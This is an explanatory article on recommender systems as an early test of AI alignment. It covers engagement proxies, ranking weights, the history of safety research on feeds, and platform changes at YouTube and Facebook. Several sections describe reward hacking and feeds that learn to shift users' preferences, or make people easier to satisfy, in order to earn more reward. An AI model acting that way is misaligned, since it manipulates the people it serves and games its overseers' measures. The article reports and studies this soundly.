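# Recommender Systems as an Early Test of AI Alignment: What the Research Found and What It Shows

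## What is a recommender system, and what would it mean to align one?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for a person from a very large number and puts them in order. The posts in a Facebook feed, the next video on YouTube, the products on Amazon's front page and the songs in a Spotify playlist all come from recommenders. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually works without a query, using the company's records about the person. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in his essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), dates the first large and widely known recommender to Amazon in the late 1990s. Netflix followed in 2000, and social media companies made recommenders central to their products only in the 2010s.

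From about 2019, some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it, began studying recommender systems as a case they could already observe. Billions of people used these machine-learning systems every day, and the systems seemed to optimize a measurable stand-in for what those people wanted. How well that description fits depends on how the systems build a feed.

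### From a billion posts to a screenful

Most large platforms share a basic design. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, drawing on public documents and their own work at companies including Meta, Google and Spotify. Moderators and automated filters remove content that breaks the platform's rules. When someone opens the app, the system has to choose from the remaining items, possibly billions, while the person waits.

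The first step is candidate generation, a fast, rough search that cuts the pool to a few hundred or a few thousand items. According to the documentation published with its feed code (X, 2026), the social network X, formerly Twitter, draws its candidates from recent posts by accounts the reader follows and from posts elsewhere on the platform that a model matches to the reader's history.

A second model then predicts how the reader would respond to each candidate. X's documentation lists fifteen responses, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering, muting the author and reporting the post, and the model estimates a probability for each from patterns in past behaviour. Narayanan summarises the logic as asking how users similar to this one engaged with posts similar to this one. The predictions are rough. On most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts they are shown,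 and even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5%. The predictions are much more accurate in aggregate than for any single person.

Next the system combines the predictions into one number per post:

Score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the response)

The model learns the probabilities from data, while engineers set the weights. Sorting posts by score gives a provisional feed, and a re-ranking step adjusts it by comparing the posts with one another. X, for example, lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August 2026, reports that an author's second post keeps 62.5% of its original score. It also reports that, of a few thousand candidate posts, 50 remain after ranking and 35 reach the screen.

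The weights are obscure but important. Social Media Today listed the weights in the August release as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. Suppose a reader follows two accounts, and one posts a holiday photo while the other posts a jab at the reader's political party. The probabilities below are invented, and the example ignores every other response and all re-ranking.

| Response | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Jab: probability | Jab: points |
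|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.200 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| Score | | | 0.127 | | 0.173 |

The jab ranks first, although the reader is five times as likely to like the photo and twice as likely to report the jab. If an engineer lowers only the reply weight, from 5 to 1, the photo scores 0.087 and the jab 0.013, so the order reverses. The switch comes at a reply weight of about 3.4. The reader's tastes and the model's predictions are the same in both cases.

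The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that a particular reader will take each action, not counts of what other people did, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out. Some users missed this and divided the report penalty of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that only a very large weight lets them affect the order of posts at all. The weights also change. In early December 2026, the commentator Mick reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and that the penalty for "not interested" had grown from 43.2 in August to 55.72. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs.

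### What engagement stands in for

Engagement is recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, watch time and return visits. Stray and colleagues define it more narrowly, as behaviours "thought to correlate with value to the user, the platform, or other stakeholders", though such a correlation can be weak or stop holding.

Companies rely on engagement anyway because they can measure it for every post within seconds. A platform's managers may want revenue, contented users who come back, and perhaps a healthier public debate, but the software can't observe any of these when it chooses a post for someone. It therefore optimises engagement as a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the managers want.

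Some errors in a proxy are measurement errors. If older people read more slowly, a system that treats time on the page as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are. Other errors appear because people adapt to the measure, as teachers do when they teach to the test. This effect is usually called Goodhart's law. Narayanan gives the example of advertisements that show earwax or toenail fungus. Advertisers have learned that because so few people click on any advertisement, a small number of morbidly curious people can make a disgusting picture count as a success. The people who recoil and leave hardly affect the figures.

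Some kinds of engagement, such as writing a reply, also take more thought than others, such as pausing over a post. Platforms have nonetheless come to rely more on the kinds that take little thought, because they are much more common. Narayanan imagines a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots because the doctor does not fit her image of one. She then lingers on an angry video and later regrets watching it. The platform records both reactions as evidence of what she likes.

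### Aligned with what?

Alignment is the degree to which a system does what the people it serves, or is meant to serve, want or would endorse. This definition leaves open which people count and what "want" means. A feed that suits its owner very well can serve its readers badly. Even for a single reader, a feed can meet one reasonable standard of what that reader wants and fail another.

One standard is what the user clicks. The argument for it is that nobody else has to decide what is good for the user. If people say they want career news during office hours but open party photos, perhaps they would rather goof off, and engineers shouldn't overrule them. But people also click on what annoys them. *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed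 715 X users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. They then compared the posts in each user's "Following" feed with those in the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to appear in "For You" than posts in line with them, which the researchers attribute to people engaging more with what they disagree with.

Another standard is what users say they want. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms (2025)* describes a test in which people chose the values they wanted in their feeds, a language model labelled posts for those values, and software re-ranked the posts to match. The new order did not correlate with the engagement-based order. This is strong evidence that the two standards differ, but weaker evidence that the stated one is right. Someone who values tolerance may have good reason to read their opponents'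 posts, and Bernstein warns against feeds that show readers only views they agree with. Data on stated preferences is also scarce because platforms survey only a tiny fraction of users. Satisfaction with a feed's controls is a poor guide because, as Stray and colleagues note, controls that do nothing can raise it.

A more demanding standard is what the user would endorse on reflection. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation (2026)* readily distinguished the content that draws engagement from the content an ideal feed should put first, and they judged each feed as a whole, trading off trustworthiness against relevance. But logs don't record reflective preferences, so someone has to infer them, and that person may get them wrong or present their own preferences as the user's. Stray and colleagues pose the case of a person with a probable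 eating disorder who asks for dieting videos. If research indicates that such videos do harm, is the platform allowed to refuse the request, or even obliged to?

A recommender can also harm people other than the user it serves. A user may love a false story about an election, share it, and never regret doing so, but the story can harm people who might not use the platform at all. Companies struggle to detect such harm because their main tool is the A/B test, in which a random group of users gets a new version of the feed and the rest keep the old one. A change that damages public debate affects both groups, so comparing them may not reveal the damage.

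There is no agreed method for choosing among these standards. Companies can add some of them to a ranking one at a time, for instance by values engineering, which means training classifiers on human labels for a chosen value and adding their scores to each item's ranking score. But a claim that a feed is misaligned is incomplete without a stated standard, because a feed that maximises clicks is aligned by definition if clicks are the only standard.

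### Learning for now and learning for later

The complaint so far is about what a feed optimises. A different worry is that a system might do better on its objective by changing its users, and this depends on how the system learns.

Supervised learning is training on past examples with known answers. The system has records of which posts people saw and whether they replied, and it adjusts itself until its predictions match those records. X's published score combines predictions of this general kind. Every term in it concerns the reader's response to one post, not what the reader will do next month.

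A bandit algorithm, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, learns from the results of its own choices. It must balance options that have worked well before against untried ones that might work better. A contextual bandit also takes account of circumstances, such as who the user is and what they have just watched. Platforms use these algorithms to automate part of their A/B testing. The standard bandit updates its estimates after each choice, but its mathematics has no way to represent how that choice could change the user.

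Reinforcement learning (RL) drops that restriction. RL means training a system to choose actions that raise its total reward over time. The *state* is the situation in which the system acts; for a recommender, that is roughly the user's history and current interests, so far as the data capture them. The *action* is what it shows. The *reward* is a number, such as minutes watched, and each action may alter the next state. Training pushes the system towards a high value of

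r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward at the next step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0 only the first term survives. A learner trained in that way, to count only the immediate reward of each action, is a myopic learner.

A made-up case shows the difference. A man watches gardening videos for 10 minutes per visit. If the system showed him angry political clips instead, he would watch for only 6 minutes on the first visit, but the clips would make him want more, and he would watch for 15 minutes on each later visit. Over three visits, he would watch 30 minutes of gardening videos or 36 minutes (6 + 15 + 15) of political clips.

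With the discount factor γ at 0, gardening wins by 10 to 6. With γ at 0.9, gardening earns 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1, while politics earns 6 + 13.5 + 12.15 = 31.65. Politics wins whenever γ is above about 0.52. Recommending politics loses four minutes today but gains more later through a preference shift, a change in what the user wants or tends to choose. Only a learner that counts later rewards is directly rewarded for causing that shift.

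The word "direct" matters because a myopic learner can still change people as a side effect. If the political clips had earned 11 minutes on the first day, the myopic system would have shown them too, and the man's tastes would have moved just as far. Some training arrangements also contain a hidden incentive, which is a way to score better that the training method does not lead the learner to find. The company running the algorithm also judges results over a longer period than the algorithm is trained to optimise. Narayanan reports that in a year-long Facebook test, extra notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it in the long term. Managers who keep whatever brings people back can favour short-term losses that lead to long-term gains, even though no individual ranking decision took those gains into account.

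### Three claims that are easy to run together

Criticism of recommenders involves three separate claims, and each needs its own support. Critics often treat evidence that a feed shows people things they don't value as evidence that the feed is manipulating them.

One claim is that a feed optimises a poor measure, one that departs from what its users want or would endorse, or from what is good for others. Researchers test this by comparing what the feed promotes with what people say they want, what they endorse on reflection, or what happens to third parties. The Stanford study is evidence of this sort, and its strength doesn't depend on whether feeds change anyone's mind.

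The incentive exists if the system would score higher when its users changed in some way that it can bring about. The gardening example is set up so that this is true. For a real platform, it depends on whether recommendations can change people's preferences at all, whether the changed users would engage more, and whether the system's objective counts that extra engagement.

The claim that the system acts on it means that a recommender has learned to pick items because of how they change the user. This is much the hardest of the three claims to establish. A learner with γ at 0.9 may never discover that changing the user raises its reward, because the reward arrives late and is hard to separate from the effects of many other influences on the user. Finding that users have changed is not enough, since a myopic ranker would change them too. Convincing evidence would be a system that gives up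 engagement today for a later gain that depends on the user having changed, and that stops doing so when its designers retrain it to ignore later rewards.

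## How did recommender systems become a subject of AI safety research?

Recommenders first appeared in safety research as an illustration. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential list of research questions, used a cleaning robot for most of its examples but online advertising for one. Suppose a program shows popular advertisements in larger type. The larger type attracts more clicks, and the program counts those clicks as popularity and enlarges the same advertisements again. Eventually, an advertisement that had a brief burst of clicks by luck dominates permanently. The paper treats this as reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers meant. Clicks no longer measure which advertisements are useful, even if users' tastes stay the same.

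Safety research took up changes in users' tastes three years later, in 2019. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues for a safety workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, pointed out that learning algorithms commonly assume their outputs don't affect the world. A feed breaks this assumption because what it shows can change what people want or drive them off the platform. The paper warned that meta-learning, in which one learning process adjusts another, can lead a system to exploit incentives to cause such changes, which would otherwise stay hidden.

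Three of the workshop paper's four authors, David Krueger, Jan Leike and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, had already worked together on *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an agenda for training AI systems on a learned model of what people want. In the workshop paper's longer successor, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) wrote that any system that learns from human feedback can do better by making the humans easier to satisfy. Krueger and Leike had begun that work at DeepMind. They saw a news feed as a familiar case of a problem that could arise in any system trained on human approval.

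Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who founded and directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), brought the idea to general readers. In 2019 he argued, in a public talk and in his book *Human Compatible*, that a feed rewarded for clicks does better by making its users more predictable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) quoted the talk and diagrammed the claim. The researchers used such diagrams to identify what a system could gain by controlling, and tried the method on a car-accident predictor that might discriminate by race and on a feed that maximises clicks. The researchers worked at Oxford, DeepMind and the University of Toronto, so by January 2020 the example had spread well beyond Berkeley. It was still an argument about what a feed could gain, and the diagram contained no data on whether any real feed had changed its users.

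### Campaigners and the Lausanne group

Other people started with complaints about feeds and looked to safety research for help. The best-known campaigners were at the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit led by Tristan Harris, a former Google employee. The centre held that technology would overwhelm human weaknesses long before it surpassed human abilities. In 2020 Harris gave a long interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. The host encouraged listeners to look into recommenders themselves, and several did so on the discussion boards where AI safety researchers also wrote.

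In Lausanne, Lê Nguyên Hoang treated the same complaint as a technical problem. His paper *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (Hoang, 2018; revised February 2020) uses YouTube as a running example and divides the work of aligning a system among five imaginary characters. Erin collects data, Dave infers from it what the world is probably like, Charlie judges how desirable that is, Bob turns Charlie's judgment into a reward, and Alice picks the videos that earn the most reward. Alice can do her job perfectly and still do harm if the reward is watch time. She also has to be very reliable, because a system that makes billions of decisions a day still makes thousands of mistakes if it is right 99.9999% of the time.

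Charlie's task is the hardest because people disagree about what is desirable. Hoang considered giving each state of the world the score that the median person would give it. This limits the influence of extreme opinions, but it assumes that a score of 5 means the same thing to everyone, and nobody has a general way to check that.

*Tournesol* (2021) describes an attempt to do Charlie's job in practice. Hoang, El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and others built Tournesol, a website where volunteers judge which YouTube videos should be recommended more often. The site's algorithm combines these judgments into its own recommendations, and the project later published its method as *Solidago* (2022). The project was small, and volunteers had written much of the code. The 2021 paper ends with a request for money, developers and a more diverse set of contributors.

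The group started with YouTube partly to recruit people. They thought scientists, engineers and politicians would agree to work on YouTube much sooner than on a hypothetical superintelligence, and that some of them would go on to the larger problem. They also hoped that an aligned feed would promote vaccination, effective charities and concern for farm animals. One reader objected that this meant aligning YouTube with the group's own values. The reader argued that supporters of any ideology could say the same of their favourite causes, and that the average meat-eater probably doesn't want videos about animal suffering.

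### The case for a new cause

The fullest argument for making recommenders a branch of safety research is Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*. They posted it on 7 May 2019 on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The post proposed feeds that would serve the preferences people would have if they knew more and had more time to think. A user might tell such a feed in plain words that she wants to get fit. Once a month, the feed might show her how she had divided her time between politics, sport and entertainment, and let her set the split she would prefer.

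Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon wanted to align recommender systems partly to improve feeds. Their main argument was that the work would help to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, because the two tasks shared five technical sub-problems.

Robustness to attack was one of the problems that recommender systems let researchers study. Intelligence agencies and marketers constantly try to manipulate large feeds, using espionage and other resources that no company's internal testers can match. Whether a feed withstands these attacks is therefore a test of robustness that a laboratory could not reproduce.

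Understanding people's values from natural language was another. A sentence carries far more information than a click, and people seem to learn their own values partly through stories and moral discussion, so language might convey those values more accurately and efficiently.

They also wanted better semi-supervised learning, which means training on a few labelled examples and a lot of unlabelled data. Careful human judgments are expensive, and a limited supply of them may limit how well anyone can align an AGI. Feeds have millions of users who give feedback of uneven quality about messy goals, such as seeing more of their friends. This makes feeds a more realistic testing ground than the simple simulations that researchers mostly used.

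The proposal also called for systems that communicate in both directions, explaining their choices and asking users what they meant. The last sub-problem was human factors, such as the biases, attention and self-knowledge of the people who supervise an AI system. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell had argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that plans for safe AI depend on these factors. Vendrov and Nixon replied that feeds hold the largest records of real human decisions, and that the field needed product designers too.

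The common theme of the list was how quickly researchers could test alignment methods. They could try a method on a deployed feed, see it fail and try another, which they cannot do with an AGI that does not exist. Vendrov and Nixon expected early successes to attract more money and researchers.

Vendrov and Nixon named three ways in which success at aligning recommender systems could backfire. The first was false confidence. People who saw their feeds as kind and trustworthy might hand more decisions to AI, even if the methods behind those feeds stopped working on more capable systems. The second was dual use. A control that reduces anger can also increase it, and a company that can serve a user's long-term goals can also use those goals to get further into her life. The third was that partial alignment might replace obvious failures with subtle ones. A feed that learned to avoid upsetting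 people might bury reports of a genocide, even though anger is the right response to them.

Vendrov and Nixon thought aligned feeds would be valuable, but that no company had built one because the research was too hard and risky for any single firm and rivals would share the benefits. They compared it with AlexNet, the neural network that made modern image recognition popular. Google neither invented nor funded AlexNet, but it invested heavily once the network had worked. On this view, companies would eventually align their feeds, and outside researchers could only make that happen sooner. Their median estimate was that 10 to 30 people working for three to five years would bring the date forward by three years. They gave about a 30% chance that their model was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis.

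An engineer on Netflix's recommender commented that he did not know what the question meant. He said the system was already aligned in the sense that people would certainly prefer its suggestions to random ones, and that without a measure of alignment he couldn't tell whether a change was progress. He added that Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not viewing time, so it ought to be aligned with whatever people choose to pay for. Another commenter thought research was beside the point because the algorithms already did what their owners intended. Both comments are about whose wants should count, which the five technical sub-problems do not settle.

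### What the estimate comes to

Vendrov and Nixon measured the direct benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. Facebook's users spent about 1 billion hours a day on the site in 2017, YouTube claimed more than 1 billion in 2019, and Netflix counted 140 million in 2017. The sum is 2.14 billion, and they used 2.4 billion as a rough total:

2.4 billion user-hours a day ÷ 24 = 100 million people using a feed at any moment, or 100 million user-years a year

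100 million user-years × 1% loss of wellbeing = 1 million QALYs lost a year

The figures for time spent are reasonably solid, but the 1% is a guess, which the proposal describes as conservative. For someone who spends an hour a day on feeds, it is equivalent to losing 36 seconds a day, or about three and a half hours a year. A loss that small would be very hard to detect in any one person, and the proposal cites no measurement of it. The proposal says the true total could plausibly be a hundred times larger or smaller, a range of 10,000 to 100 million QALYs.

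To estimate the benefit to AGI alignment, they borrowed two figures from 80,000 Hours: that the problem was worth 3 billion QALYs a year, and that doubling the $10 million a year then going into it would reduce the risk from AI by about 1%. They guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1 to 10% of AGI alignment, though they could imagine 0.1% or 90%. Multiplying the 1% by that guess gave a reduction in AI risk of 0.01 to 0.1%. They then converted everything into 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scores.

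| Benefit | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better recommenders | 8 | 6–8 | 6–7 | 20–23 |
| Lower risk from AI | 15 | 6–8 | 2–3 | 23–26 |

Vendrov added a note that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything". He was right to be cautious, because the table is inconsistent with the text. On the table's scale, seven points separate 1 million QALYs from 3 billion, so two points are roughly a factor of ten. The second row scores three points higher than the first, which makes the benefit to AGI alignment about thirty times the direct benefit. But in the text, the benefit to AGI alignment is 0.01 to 0.1% of 3 billion QALYs a year, or only 300,000 to 3 million. The direct benefit is about the same size, given that Vendrov and Nixon expected that doubling the effort would solve much, perhaps all, of the recommender problem.

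Their figures also count against the proposal as a way of reducing AI risk. They thought that doubling the effort on recommenders would take about 100 more people and cost $10 million a year, at $100,000 each. By the estimate they borrowed, spending the same sum directly on AGI alignment would reduce the risk by 1%, which is ten to a hundred times as much as the recommender work would.

### Shah's objections and the 2021 correction

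The forum awarded the proposal one of its May 2019 prizes. Rohin Shah, a former CHAI researcher, made the most probing criticism two years later. The machine-learning podcast TalkRL introduces him as a DeepMind research scientist and the editor of the *Alignment Newsletter*, which summarised new safety research.

Shah began with the evidence for Vendrov and Nixon's claim that feeds were damaging relationships, reducing cognitive capacity and radicalising people. They had cited four sources. Two were news articles, which Shah disregarded. The third, a study of users' beliefs about Facebook's algorithm, described people using Facebook to maintain relationships. The fourth did associate phones with reduced cognitive capacity, but Shah asked why anyone should blame recommenders when email could as easily be the cause. He remained unsure whether recommenders were a major problem.

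Harris did not persuade Shah either. In Shah's account of the 80,000 Hours interview, the host pointed out that WhatsApp has similar ill effects without a recommender, which suggests that recommenders may not be the cause. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible and treated this as support for his argument.

Shah also objected that without a clear problem to fix, nobody can tell whether a change to a feed will do good or harm. Vendrov had suggested training feeds on people's considered judgments about what they had watched. Shah replied that people might reject everything that was merely fun and then stop using the product, or that a model trained on too few judgments might give a high score to something terrible that was not in its training data. Vendrov had also suggested letting users steer a feed in plain language. Shah said they might use this to collect evidence that their political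 opponents are awful, and become more polarised.

This objection weakens the estimate more than the one about evidence does. The 1 million QALYs measure the gap between today's feeds and better ones, so the estimate could hold even if today's feeds do no net harm, but it depends on knowing which feeds are better. Suppose a redesign has a 55% chance of raising wellbeing on feeds by 1% and a 45% chance of lowering it by 1%. The expected benefit is then 100,000 QALYs a year instead of 1 million. If the chances are reversed, the redesign does that much expected harm, because the size of the audience multiplies losses as well as gains.

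Shah also thought that people mainly concerned about AGI should work on AGI alignment directly. The two fields need similar skills, so few people would be suited only to recommenders, and he expected little of the work on recommenders to carry over to AGI because he thought recommenders do not make plans. The arithmetic above supports his view of which field should take priority. The best reply is probably the Lausanne group's argument that feeds attract people and money that would never have gone to AGI, but neither side had figures for that. Hoang himself thought the work would be harder than the proposal suggested, because video makers adapt to every change in a feed, but he still valued feeds as practice for alignment.

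Vendrov conceded that the evidence of specific harms was weak and speculative, a view he said he had come to over the previous year. On 18 October 2021 the authors added a correction to the post acknowledging this and saying that their main argument did not strongly depend on the passage about harms, but they did not change the estimate. Vendrov still believed that training feeds on considered judgments, adding language interfaces and opening feeds to outside researchers would probably do good whether or not feeds were doing damage. Shah asked in reply why altruists should expect to do better than the companies' own staff, unless someone could identify a gap between the companies' incentives and the public good.

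### From forum posts to joint research

By then Vendrov and Nixon had found collaborators for their 2019 proposal. One was Jonathan Stray, who had studied computer science, built software for investigative reporters and taught journalism at Columbia University. He was a research fellow at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings technology companies and civil society groups together, before he moved to Berkeley, where CHAI (2021) announced on 1 June that he had joined as a visiting scholar. The next month he published *What are you optimizing for?* with Vendrov, Nixon, Steven Adler and CHAI's Dylan Hadfield-Menell (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021). The paper used safety researchers' general definition of alignment, which is that an AI system should act on the values of the person or body it acts for. But whereas the 2019 proposal had begun with AGI, this paper began with cases in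 which companies had already changed their feeds for the sake of values such as wellbeing and accuracy.

Stray (2021) got around the objection about missing harms in *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize*. He accepted that social media algorithms did not seem to be a main cause of country-level polarisation, but argued that in an already polarised country, a feed could still be a useful place to intervene. The aim would be to make conflict more constructive without suppressing it. Shah cited the paper as an example of recommender work he liked.

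Work on incentives continued alongside this. Two papers, *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) and *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), the latter from CHAI, dealt with feeds that learn to influence their users in order to get more reward later. Safety theorists were also using feeds as a stock example. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), a mathematical paper whose acknowledgements include Russell and CHAI, cites click-driven feeds that spread clickbait as a sign that misspecified goals were starting to matter in the real world. *Discovering Agents* (2022), on how to tell whether a system counts as an agent, repeats the suggestion that feeds push users towards extreme views because those are easier to predict.

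By August 2022 the subject had its own name, which appears in the title of *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (2022). The paper used a toy simulation to test whether keeping users on a platform is a good proxy for benefiting society. It found that competition between recommenders generally left the simulated society better off.

The largest collaboration was the survey by Stray and colleagues, first released in July 2022. CHAI lists 21 contributors from industry, universities and civil society, whose specialities included AI alignment, law, psychology, journalism and political science. They catalogued the values that matter for feeds, showed how social scientists measure them, and set out ways for designers to build those values into feeds and for governments to regulate feeds. The survey differed considerably from the 2019 proposal, in which better feeds had mattered chiefly as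 practice for AGI.

### Where the people went

Vendrov continued to work on language, a theme of the 2019 proposal. The computer science bibliography dblp lists two 2022 papers about recommenders that can interpret subjective descriptions of what a user wants, which he wrote with Craig Boutilier, one of the survey's contributors, and others. In 2023 he co-wrote a paper with Deep Ganguli, Esin Durmus and others on using language models in Polis, a website that maps agreement and disagreement in large groups. His profile in the career directory The Org, *Ivan Vendrov*, lists software engineering jobs at Google, a company he co-founded called Omni, a technical post at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and research at the image-generation company Midjourney.

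Micah Carroll, the lead author of CHAI's paper on preference shifts, later mentored a project on misalignment in language models at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. CHAI's *Progress Report* records that the four students who finished doctorates in the year to April 2023 went to DeepMind, Berkeley AI Research, Carnegie Mellon University and the safety research company FAR.ai, though it is unclear whether any of them had worked on feeds.

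Stray stayed at CHAI, where he is now a senior scientist, and remained interested in polarisation as the technology changed. In 2026 he describes his subject as the effect of AI on human conflict. Most of the dangers he lists come from language models, which he says make people more certain that they are right and give different facts to different sides.

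## What happened when platforms changed what their feeds optimise?

Platforms have repeatedly replaced the measures their feeds optimise, usually because the old measure rewarded something that users or managers disliked. These changes help test the claim that engagement is a poor measure. Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which sometimes had reasons to make the results look good.

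Stray and colleagues collected several such changes in *What are you optimizing for?*. Clickbait was one of the earliest problems, because feeds that showed people whatever they were most likely to click rewarded tempting headlines even when the articles had little substance. Yahoo and Facebook responded by taking dwell time into account, which is how long a reader stays on a page before returning to the feed. Simple formulas like this still missed a lot of clickbait, so Facebook and the news app Flipboard trained classifiers on headlines that people had labelled as clickbait or not. These classifiers worked better than hand-made formulas alone.

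The clickbait work is typical of values engineering. Designers notice a bad outcome, identify the kind of content behind it, and usually train a classifier to detect that content. They can then use the classifier to re-rank posts, add its output to the training objective, or leave the ranking formula alone and favour new versions of the feed that show less of the unwanted content.

Spotify applied the same approach to fairness between musicians. A few stars tend to get most of the attention on a music service, and lesser-known artists may leave if nobody hears them. Spotify therefore counted a playlist as fair if it included artists at different levels of popularity. Twitter tried a more ambitious set of measures for "healthy conversation", which covered whether people paid attention to the same topics, agreed on basic facts, heard a variety of views and were receptive to them. A prototype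 used models trained on human labels.

Stray and colleagues mainly criticise values engineering for being reactive. Each problem takes months or years to fix, and designers fix only the problems that they and their friends happen to notice. A fix can also replace a visible problem with one that is harder to measure. They give the example of a feed that switches from optimising clicks to optimising time spent, which may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

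### YouTube: clicks, watch time and satisfaction

In 2012, YouTube switched from favouring videos that drew clicks to favouring videos that kept people watching. The Next Web (2012) reported that the company changed its suggested videos in August and its search results in October. YouTube said in its post *Why We Focus on Watch Time* that the old system had rewarded thumbnails of cleavage. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on one video after another and find only people in their bedrooms talking about the match. After the change, views immediately fell by 20%, while total viewing time rose.

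The post said the company trusted the new measure because it took more watching as a sign that people were happier. It also gave commercial reasons. The average household watched several hours of television a day, YouTube wanted a larger share of that time, and longer viewing meant more revenue.

The 2012 system counted viewing time for the next video and for later videos in the same session, which left some room for it to score higher by changing its users. But a session is short, and a system can predict its length without planning to change anyone.

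Some video makers quickly responded by shortening their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, while others lengthened theirs to get more minutes of viewing. YouTube told both groups that these tactics might not work.

Watch time also counted viewing that people regretted. *On YouTube's recommendation system*, which the company published later, gives the example of people who sometimes stay up late watching random videos. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Because few people answer surveys, it trained a model to predict the rating each viewer would give, and checked the predictions against real answers kept out of the training data. Fortune (2019) reported that, seven years after the move to watch time, the company had not yet decided how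 a measure of "quality watch time" would work.

The surveys also had limits, because someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, YouTube therefore had people rate the quality of videos and channels, and trained classifiers on their ratings. After YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they did not subscribe to.

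Quality and engagement do not always conflict. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. The feed had been promoting videos that did badly even by the company's own engagement measure, perhaps because they held people's attention briefly and then put them off. YouTube had an interest in publicising this figure, and it did not publish a comparable one for viewers' satisfaction. We therefore know that its staff found clicks and watch time inadequate, but not how much better the replacement was. On its current help page, YouTube says it aims to maximise "long-term viewer satisfaction" and lists survey responses as only one signal among many.

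### Facebook: "meaningful social interactions"

Outsiders know more about Facebook's change because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave internal documents to Congress and the US financial regulator in 2021. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour interactions with friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to lower wellbeing. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The company also had a less publicised motive. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff feared people might eventually stop using the site.

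The new metric was called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Staff built the first version in just over a month, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article based on the leaked documents. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments to predict how many new posts people would write after getting more likes or comments. The weights therefore partly reflected what would keep people posting, as well as what people found meaningful. At launch they were:

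| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report that some replies to invitations earned 30 points, not 15. A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different words or symbols. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

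The formula favoured arguments because it counted the words in a comment and ignored their tone. A five-word insult from a stranger earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, while a friend's like earned 1 and a friend's heart emoji 5, assuming friends' responses kept their full value. The survey had not prepared the company for this. Jenna Burrell, of the research group Data & Society, noted that the documents did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Many respondents had also said they cared little about having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with no added text earned five times as much as a like.

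MSI met the company's short-term needs by slowing the fall in comments and mostly raising the number of people using Facebook each day. The reports differ on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz cite tests from August 2018 in which it fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the 2019 research note that Metz describes recorded more time spent looking at the feed. One memo reported that users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many thought their feeds had got worse.

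Publishers and politicians complained too. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that his site's most divisive posts were spreading while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. One list mocking white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. In November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other publishers got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. The following spring, two researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team had increased its share of negative posts from half to 80% because of the new algorithm.

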